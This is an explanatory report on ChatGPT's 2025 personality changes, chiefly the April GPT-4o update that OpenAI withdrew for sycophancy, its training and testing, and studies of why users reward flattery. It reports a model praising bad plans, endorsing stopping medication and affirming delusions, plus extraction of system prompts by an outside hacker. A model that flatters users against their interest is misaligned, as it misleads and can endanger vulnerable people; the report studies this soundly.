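# ChatGPT's personality changes in 2025: what users noticed and what internal tests caught

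## How ChatGPT's personality is set, changed and tested

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to reply to what users type, and OpenAI updates or replaces that model several times a year. Twice in 2025, a change altered the chatbot's manner so much that users protested and the company backed down. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most ordinary conversations, then withdrew the update within days because its answers were far too flattering. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with a new model, GPT-5, but restored the old one for paying customers after an outcry. OpenAI had tested both models before release, so the two episodes help show when a company detects a change in a model's character through its own tests and when users find it instead.

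A model's personality is the recurring manner of its answers, including how warm, long or formal they are and how readily they flatter. It is distinct from the model's abilities, since a model can become much friendlier without getting better or worse at algebra. Using the term does not mean that the model has an inner life. A personality shift is a change in that manner between two versions of a model, whether or not anyone intended it. Sycophancy, the trait at issue in April, means flattering or agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. For example, a model is being sycophantic if it tells a student that her broken proof is brilliant, but not if it confirms that a correct proof is correct.

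ChatGPT uses the default model unless the user chooses another, so a change in that model's personality reaches everyone who leaves the settings alone. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April withdrawal, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quotes a Reddit exchange in which Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, wrote that a default palatable to everyone was "not feasible but we need to get somewhere".

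### Training and standing instructions

Most of a model's manner comes from post-training, the training done after the base model is built. A base model can continue a text plausibly but has no settled way of addressing a user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's longer account of the April failure, describes how OpenAI turns a base model into a chatbot. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers to a prompt and the training process scores them, then adjusts the model slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

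The scores are called reward signals. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. How the model turns out depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how much weight it gives each one.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model writes two replies, one naming the flaw and one praising the plan. A signal for accuracy gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.5, while a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If accuracy carries 80% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.58. At equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody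 at the company asked for it. A developer can also train against flattery by scoring replies for it directly. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used that score in training GPT-5, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-test report released with the model.

The system prompt takes effect later, when someone is using the model. It is a set of standing instructions that OpenAI places before every conversation, and the model processes them together with the user's words. OpenAI did not publish these instructions for GPT-4o, but an outside user extracted them, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the wording before and after the company's emergency fix in April. The older text included the line "Try to match the user's vibe", which the newer text replaced with "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

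Editing the prompt doesn't change the model itself and requires no new data or training. OpenAI could therefore change it late on the Sunday, by which time it had concluded that the update was not working as intended. Restoring the previous version of GPT-4o also required no training, but it took about 24 hours from the Monday because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Training a new version takes much more work. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to the training separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates the whole. By early May 2025, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o this way in about a year.

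OpenAI describes system prompts as easy to modify but more limited in their effect than changes in post-training. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this. The study gave three small, freely available models 11 personalities, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a sycophantic one, once by training and once by system prompt alone. Each model then answered 500 prompts with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and a separate program predicted from each answer which personality the model was supposed to have. Models with only a system prompt often fell back into the tone of a generic helpful assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character.

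It is less clear how far this applies to ChatGPT. The three models were far smaller than any OpenAI offers as a default, the personalities were deliberately strong, and few ordinary users order a chatbot to break character. Prompting's disadvantage also varied by model. When Maiya and colleagues used another model to judge which answers were more coherent, the trained version beat the prompted one in 89% and 93% of comparisons for two of the models, but in only about 57% for the third, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. It seems, then, that a system prompt can adjust a personality quickly but may not be able to cancel the effects of training.

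### The checks before a release

OpenAI's account of May 2025 also listed the checks that a new version went through before all users received it:

- Offline evaluations take in a fixed set of prompts and put out scores for the model's answers, on matters such as mathematics, coding, general usefulness and personality.
- Hands-on testing, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", takes in free conversations between the model and experienced staff and puts out their judgement of how it behaves.
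- Safety evaluations take in malicious requests and high-stakes questions, for instance about suicide or health, and put out a verdict on whether the model meets the company's safety bar.
- A/B tests take in everyday use by a small number of customers who get the new version, and put out ratings, choices between side-by-side answers and usage figures, which the company compares with those for the existing version.

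OpenAI also tested its most powerful models for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the models to find new weaknesses.

These checks can find different problems. An offline evaluation measures only what its designers thought to include. A thousand mathematics problems marked for correct answers will not show that the model has started to call every question wonderful. To catch that, the evaluation must include messages likely to elicit flattery, and its scoring must penalise flattery. Hands-on testers don't work from a fixed list, so they can notice problems nobody foresaw. But their verdict rests on what OpenAI calls judgement and taste, and one person's unease is difficult to weigh against good scores. OpenAI faced that choice in April, when some testers felt that the model was slightly off but the offline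 evaluations and the A/B test looked good.

The checks also differed in their power to stop a release. In April 2025, safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stopped the release by rule. These evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI measured some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and invented facts, but mainly to track its progress over time. A model's strange personality could therefore worry people at the company without any rule stopping its release.

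### Detection, preference and diagnosis

Tests and user reports can each be right about one of three questions and wrong about another: whether two versions differ (detection), which one people like better (preference), and what has changed (diagnosis).

If a café quietly switched to cheaper beans, a regular might notice at the first sip that the coffee was different and tell the owner to clean the machine. She would have detected the change but misdiagnosed its cause. Another customer, who never compares one week with the next, might show a preference without detecting the change, by rating his coffee a little lower after the switch.

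An A/B test collects many ratings from users who may not know that they are trying a new version. A thumbs-up doesn't include a reason, so the company learns which version people rate higher on average and may learn little else. For example, in its *Model Release Notes* for 12 August 2024, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new GPT-4o. It added that it would like to explain exactly how the answers differed but was still working out how to measure and describe such differences.

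In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them excessively. When the old system prompt became public, its line about matching the user's vibe seemed to be the cause, and one OpenAI employee had already attributed the problem to unintended effects of the system message. Willison drew the same conclusion but later corrected it. OpenAI had confirmed that the line was not the cause, and other observers pointed out that it had been in the prompt since long before the flattery began. The new wording was a stopgap until the rollback was complete, and any improvement it brought did not show that the old wording had caused the problem.

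Changes in a model are hard to detect partly because it does not always give the same answer twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks. But when they put the same questions to the same version again, its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between an old and a new version may therefore not reflect a real change. A single user with two odd answers has even weaker evidence, unless the change is very large or many other people report the same thing.

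### Updates under the old name and open replacements

OpenAI recorded updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025, all under the same name. In January 2025 it announced that the model had become a bit more enthusiastic in its use of emoji, but by the end of March early testers reported fewer of them. The note for the 25 April update mentioned better handling of memory and scientific problems, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". It gave users no reason to expect flattery, and the model's name in the menu stayed the same.

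In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) distinguish changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as the system prompt or the rules that decide which model answers a question. Either can alter what a user sees while the public name stays the same. They call a change silent if it materially affects behaviour and the company does not disclose it. The April update was not fully silent, because it came with a note, but the note left out what mattered. They also distinguish a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a whole product line, from a snapshot, which is one fixed version with its own identifier. None of the seven providers they examined that run both a chatbot and a service for software developers disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. One person did the scoring, a co-author checked the evidence, and the findings describe 2026. Still, they suggest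 that outsiders have to rely on release notes and the chatbot's answers to date a personality shift.

Users can more easily tell that a model has changed when it is replaced openly. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 with a new name and a public launch, and OpenAI removed the option to choose the older models, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down* reported. But complaints about an open replacement are harder to interpret. People who objected to GPT-4o in late April had mostly been told to expect little change, so their objections are fairly good evidence about the model's answers. A complaint in August might concern the new model's manner, the loss of a familiar product, or the loss of the choice, and the complaint alone does not always show which. Once GPT-4o was back, though, people could compare the two models by asking them the same question.

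### Timeline

- 24–25 April 2025: OpenAI rolled out the updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT.
- 27–29 April 2025: It changed the system prompt late on the 27th and began a full rollback on the 28th, which took about a day.
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 began to replace GPT-4o as the default. As each account received the new model, the older ones vanished from it with no notice period, as Willison (2025) recorded.
- 8–12 August 2025: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on the 8th to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the Plus plan. By the 12th it was in the menu for all paying users without a change of settings, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.
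- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. When OpenAI (2026) announced the date two weeks earlier, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose.

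## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, from approval to rollback

Most of what outsiders know about the April update comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its own on 2 May 2025, a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) appeared in The New York Times in November and drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on the main events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's own testers had identified the flattery before the launch, which affects how much of the failure was due to the tests and how much to the people who read the results.

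### The training changes

Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o for this update, each with a slightly different training recipe. They wanted a model that was better at science and coding and had better intuition. OpenAI said the changes it combined included better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory, the feature that carries details from a user's earlier conversations into later ones. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company's early assessment was that each may also have made the model slightly more sycophantic, and that together they made it too sycophantic.

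OpenAI gave the most detail about one change, a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's answers. These clicks are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes as a whole weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not disclose what the primary signal measures or how much weight any signal had.

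The invented scores for the flawed business plan show how two harmless-looking changes can do this. The candid reply scored 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for users' clicks, while the flattering reply scored 0.5 and 0.9. Suppose accuracy starts with all the weight. If one change moves 20% of the weight to clicks, the candid reply still wins, by 0.72 to 0.58. A second change of the same size gives the same result when tested alone. Together, the changes give clicks 40% of the weight and the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64, which engineers would not have seen by testing each change separately.

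It isn't clear whether OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training before the April update. In its first statement, on 29 April, the company said it used this feedback in general to teach models how to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it wrote that the update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on the feedback. Willison took this to be the first such use and was surprised, because OpenAI had been collecting the clicks for a couple of years. Both statements could be accurate if the company had previously used the clicks in some other way, for example to choose training examples. If clicks had already influenced the training of earlier models, restoring an earlier version would not have removed their effect.

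Staff who examined the update's components after the launch decided that they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, told Reddit users that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). The explanation is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know. But neither of OpenAI's accounts includes the obvious check of training the same model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappears. Georgetown Law noted that, as of July, the company had released only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them.

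### What each check found

Staff first narrowed the candidates to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The offline evaluations of the model they eventually chose generally looked good, especially those of its behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that these tests had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Evidently, a flattering answer would have lowered the model's score on too few of the test prompts.

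OpenAI published no safety scores for the update, but a bad result would have blocked the release, so the model presumably passed. Most of these evaluations covered malicious users, not people who want praise for a bad plan. The questions about suicide and health were more relevant, yet within days of the launch users were posting replies that praised people for giving up their medication. This suggests that the tests did not include such messages or did not penalise such answers.

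A candidate that staff came to call HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that the tests "seemed to indicate" that the few people who had received the new version liked it. Neither account gives the number of users, the length of the test or the size of HH's lead.

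Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He had come from consumer technology companies. In early 2023, OpenAI had contracted an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, which Turley recalled as controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the practice, saying that returning users show ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. But people may also return to a chatbot because it flatters them, and the return rate alone cannot distinguish between these reasons.

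Hands-on testing went less well. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. The team thought the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. It had spent years making the chatbot sound less like a cautious robot and more like a warm friend, so a dislike of warmth is unlikely to explain its objection.

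No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but this work was not yet part of the process. OpenAI had, however, put the goal in its Model Spec, which describes an assistant that exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, pointed out in Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec devotes an entire section to sycophancy. The company had also conceded that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Creative Collaboration's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone* (2025) quoted that statement four days before the update reached everyone.

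Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a suitable test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. In one common design, testers ask a model the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer.

It is less certain that a test of this design would have caught HH. Most of the complaints were about lavish praise and approval of poor decisions, and a model can flatter users while getting every fact right. To catch that, OpenAI would have had to check the model's answers to bad plans, unsound beliefs and ordinary questions for unearned praise. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations when HH failed, but had not finished them in time.

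### The decision to launch

OpenAI had favourable data from users, but its own expert testers had unfavourable impressions of the update. It later described the choice as whether to withhold the update, despite its good results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and admitted within a week of completing the rollout that this had been the wrong decision.

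The choice was probably less foolish at the time than it looks now, since the specialist testers had no sycophancy score to support their objection that HH validated people too much. But the A/B result did not address this objection, because people who enjoy being validated may well rate such a model highly.

OpenAI also had options besides releasing HH or nothing, since several other candidates had reached the A/B test. Staff could also have written a few dozen prompts that invited flattery and compared HH's answers with the existing model's. That would have given others at the company evidence to inspect, not just an impression. Neither account mentions whether anyone proposed this comparison.

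Neither account names the person who approved the release. In July, Georgetown Law listed this as an open question, along with what threshold an update had to reach. It also pointed to a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing. The known facts about HH do not suggest that haste was the main problem, though the timing is suggestive. OpenAI ran its usual checks, lacked one that it needed, and overruled the specialists whose check had worked. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to follow up on their concern.

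### What the testers had identified

On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some of its expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that happened before the launch and concerned HH, the team had correctly identified the specific problem, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

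Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's statement covers only explicit flags raised in hands-on testing, and in the same sentence the company acknowledged that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". A team can discuss a problem in a chat channel without anyone entering it in a launch review. The channel may also have dealt with GPT-4o in general. The reporters mention the channel in their account of HH's review but don't date it. And if only "some" testers were more concerned about tone, others may have worried about flattery.

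Both accounts have weaknesses. OpenAI was writing under heavy criticism and had a reason to present the problem as one that nobody had quite seen. The employees were speaking months later, and hindsight could easily have turned "it felt off" into "it was sycophantic". Still, three people described the Slack channel, which is a specific thing to remember. It seems more likely than not that team members were using the word before HH was released. OpenAI has not published the channel's creation date, which would settle the matter.

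OpenAI wrote that some testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but did not describe their instructions in that statement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives a third version of the story, in which someone told the testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. That version should be set aside because it misreports what OpenAI wrote. The difference matters because poor instructions would be a fault in the test, whereas overruling testers who had raised a vaguely worded concern would be a fault in the decision.

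### Rollout and complaints

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Altman announced on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI claimed better "vibes", formatting and intuition about users' needs but shared no new benchmark scores, because such improvements were harder to quantify. In its release notes, OpenAI promised a model that was more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. This closely resembles the eagerness to keep a conversation going that had bothered the Model Behavior team, but OpenAI presented it as an improvement.

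Complaints began at once. One Reddit user reported pitching a business that would sell literal "shit on a stick". ChatGPT called the idea "not just smart" but "genius" and, by the user's account, advised investing $30,000. Willison called this his favourite example. Josh Whiton, a self-described AI philosopher, asked about his IQ in misspelled, ungrammatical English. ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145 and added that comparing him with most people "almost insults the quality of mind you're aiming to develop" (VentureBeat, 2025).

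Other examples were more alarming. An account that often criticises AI wrote to ChatGPT as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family, believing that the family had sent radio signals through the walls. The chatbot replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A Reddit user said ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication. Gerken reported in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on that case.

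A single screenshot is weak evidence, because the person posting it can leave out earlier instructions, and several of these prompts were written to provoke a bad reply. But the Reddit user with the business idea also shared the prompt, and the model was still live, so anyone who doubted the reply could test it. Users also described the same problem across the posts, and they identified it correctly, though they could only guess at its cause.

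The screenshots could not show how often HH flattered people in ordinary use or how many of them minded. Lots of users seemed to like it, according to *The dangers of sycophancy*, an issue of Transformer's newsletter about the rollback. To get a real count, an outsider would have had to send hundreds of identical prompts to the old and new versions, and it is uncertain whether anyone could. Neowin reported that developers could not yet access the update through OpenAI's API, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that one of the model names available to developers still pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was running.

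The critics included Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face. By Saturday 26 April, The Decoder had quoted Altman admitting that the model "glazes too much" (slang for heavy flattery) and promising a fix. OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", although he thought some parts of it were very good.

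### The new instructions and the rollback

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. The main source for the exact wording of the old and new prompts is a hacker calling himself Pliny the Liberator, who claimed on X to have extracted both. OpenAI in effect confirmed the line about matching the user's vibe when it denied that the line was to blame.

In the old prompt, reproduced in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences as the conversation went on, keep the conversation natural and show "genuine curiosity". In the new prompt, OpenAI told it to engage "warmly yet honestly", maintain professionalism and avoid sycophantic flattery. A longer extract in CL4R1T4S's *ChatGPT Personality v2 Change* (2025), a file in a public collection of leaked prompts, shows that OpenAI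 also limited the model to one short follow-up question, asked only when natural, unless the user requested more. Unlike the instruction about flattery, this limit addressed the model's eagerness to keep talking, which the Model Behavior team had noticed before the launch.

OpenAI did not expect the patch to be enough. Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, wrote on Monday that GPT-4o "should be slightly better" and would continue to improve during the week. The Decoder reported that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that a prompt alone could switch off sycophancy that came from training. OpenAI later wrote that it had wanted to mitigate much of the harm quickly, but it published no measurements of how well it succeeded. The patched version of HH was standard for less than a day before OpenAI began to remove it.

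On Monday 28 April, the teams that worked on ChatGPT gathered in an improvised war room at the San Francisco headquarters to find out what had gone wrong, and OpenAI began the full rollback. Free users had the earlier version by Tuesday morning, and Altman said that paying users would have it later that day. For some hours, then, "GPT-4o" was a different model for free and paying users, so a complaint or compliment posted that Tuesday is poor evidence about either version unless the user's plan is known.

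### The version that came back

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from late March that employees called GG. That version was also somewhat sycophantic. On Sunday, the night before the rollback began, Altman had posted that the last couple of updates made GPT-4o too sycophantic. OpenAI's release notes list the two most recent updates at that point as those of 27 March and 25 April, so he appears to have been criticizing GG, the model OpenAI was about to restore, as well as HH.

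OpenAI had a reason not to roll back GG as well. GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose them. Since each update changes a single model's abilities and manner together, a rollback cannot undo one and keep the other. OpenAI could remove the worst of the flattery with little loss because HH was only a few days old. To remove GG's flattery too, it would have had to give up a month-old improvement that many users valued, or train a new version.

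Sources disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a November 2024 snapshot. OpenAI at first wrote only of "an earlier version with more balanced behavior", which could describe either that snapshot or the March 2025 version that immediately preceded the April update. But on 2 May it wrote that it had returned to "the previous GPT-4o version", and in the release notes that it had reverted the most recent update, which suggests the March version. Returning to the November version would also have undone the January update, which had extended the model's knowledge by seven months, and OpenAI mentioned no such loss.

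The November date may come from how OpenAI names versions for developers. When OpenAI released the March version, it had not yet given it its own dated name, but expected to within weeks. Someone checking the dated versions of GPT-4o at the end of April could have found November's as the latest one before the update. This explanation is a guess, but the evidence for GG is much stronger in any case, since it includes OpenAI's own description and the internal name that employees gave to reporters.

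Users had noticed GG's manner too. CTV News later reported that in late March one user described a shift from neutral, cold answers to a personality that "just talks like a youth pastor". By 21 April, before HH had gone out to everyone, ChatGPT's relentless positivity was in the news, and eWeek described Reddit threads with thousands of upvotes complaining that ChatGPT would not push back on even users' worst ideas. After the rollback, eWeek traced the trouble to the March update. The timing supports Altman's account, although the late March complaint might be about a version older than GG.

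Those earlier complaints led to no rollback, but HH led to one within three days of reaching everyone, probably because the change was abrupt and its results were easy to ridicule. OpenAI's release notes list only one more change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 arrived in August, a 12 May edit to the system instructions about generating images. If the notes are complete, the model that users were complaining about in mid-April remained the default for another 14 weeks.

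Some of the first signs had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". Since GG came out only on 27 March, an earlier version may well have prompted many of these emails. The reporters blame a series of updates in early 2025 without singling one out.

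The people who wrote those emails were delighted with ChatGPT, and would presumably have counted as satisfied in an A/B test. OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters did not match each case to a version of the model, and we can't tell from a list of cases how many of these people would have become ill anyway. But they reported that ChatGPT kept acting as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer, after the public complaints about HH had died down.

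## Why a small user test favoured an update that the public rejected

HH won its A/B test, yet OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after it reached everyone. Test users and the public had the same model, so either the test missed something about users' opinions, or most people's opinions never changed and a minority made most of the complaints. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail, but it published no results from them, so the rest of the explanation has to come from research on flattery and on A/B tests in general.

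### The appeal of flattery

The best evidence that people reward flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford-led study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. The researchers first measured how often replies from 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models' replies did so 49% more often than people's. For 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models' replies still supported the writer in 51% of cases.

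The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from such posts and read a single reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. As in an A/B test, each participant rated one version without seeing the other.

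Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, or roughly half a point to a point on a seven-point scale. Where Cheng and colleagues compared them, trust was 6 to 9% higher and the intention to return was 13% higher. But the endorsing replies made people surer that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. Their willingness to make amends fell by 10 to 28%. A company that chose between these two models by ratings and return visits would have picked the one that made people less willing to make amends.

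Most participants seem not to have recognised the flattery. They often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they judged the two kinds of model objective at the same rate. The models rarely told people outright that they were right. When one user admitted having told a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed when they were not, a model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said users know that models flatter but do not realise what it does to them. Both findings can be true if people know that models flatter in general but miss it in their own conversations.

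HH's flattery was much easier to spot. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, but this did not significantly affect the quality ratings. Their results suggest that HH's test users may have rewarded it for taking their side, and give less support to the idea that users enjoyed extravagant praise.

The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, while OpenAI was comparing HH with a model that already flattered people somewhat. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a closer comparison, in which 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, and the others were told to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic. Participants rated the objective version lower than all the others for respect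 and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the model without special instructions, which already agreed with users most of the time. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain that a larger A/B test would detect. Still, the result gives a reason to doubt that extra flattery alone explains why HH won the test.

Large collections of human ratings show a modest preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three such collections. One of them, Chatbot Arena, resembles OpenAI's side-by-side comparisons because ordinary users vote between two answers. The more agreeable answer won in 28% of cases and the less agreeable one in 20%, while the two were equally agreeable in 52%. Much of this preference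 was harmless because users were often right. But when they made claims about morals or relationships that the grader considered invalid, the gap grew from 9 to 23 percentage points. In a collection that sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values, the less agreeable answer won slightly more often when users made such claims.

The newsletter Interconnects AI suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens in a live user test. Someone who has just described their business plan has a reason to favour an answer that praises it.

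OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback probably made HH more agreeable in training, but the idea that the same bias decided the A/B test is an inference. Test users may also have liked HH for its intended improvements in science, coding and memory.

### Ratings in the moment

Users' clicks on single answers don't measure how they will feel after fifty answers. In its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company did not publish data showing such a change for HH.

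An experiment with a related trait suggests how quickly appeal can fade. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the aloof ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the friendly versions and risen for the aloof ones. People never rated the friendly versions as more helpful than the aloof ones.

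Measuring return visits would not necessarily have exposed the problem either. Kirk and colleagues found that people became more attached to the friendly models even as they enjoyed them less, and that these models increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. Since OpenAI counted daily returns in HH's favour, a longer test with the same measures might have made HH look even better.

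The appeal of sycophancy may wear off more slowly than that of friendliness, or not at all. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss personal problems over three weeks and 12 sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or with no AI. Those who used the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than the others did, and felt increasingly understood. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was small and came from an exploratory measure. Ratings of individual answers would not have revealed it, because the people affected were happy with the answers.

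These results help explain how an A/B test could miss slow harm, but they do less to explain why the public rejected HH within a weekend, when hardly anyone had used it for more than three days. Repetition may still have played a part, because a heavy user can receive 50 answers in a day, and a compliment that is easy to ignore once may become irritating when repeated. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a later study of complaints about ChatGPT's flattery, includes one from a Reddit user who wanted to scream because every answer to a technical question opened with praise for the question.

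### What an average can hide

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people try a new version of a chatbot. Of these, 600 mildly prefer it, 150 strongly dislike it and 250 don't care. If a mild preference scores +1, a strong dislike −3 and indifference 0, the total is 600 − 450 = 150, so the new version wins with an average of +0.15. A simple vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so the new version wins by far more, with 80% of the vote (600 of the 750 people with an opinion).

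The company then releases the new version to 500 million people. If the test group was typical, 75 million of them strongly dislike it. The test was accurate, but a product manager who saw only the average would not expect such a strong reaction. The angry users' score would have to be −4 to bring the average down to zero, and a simple vote would favour the new version however angry they were.

Other online products have had the same problem. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), an account of testing at LinkedIn, describes a promoted feature that did not harm other parts of the site on average but made engagement more unequal between users. LinkedIn eventually cancelled the feature.

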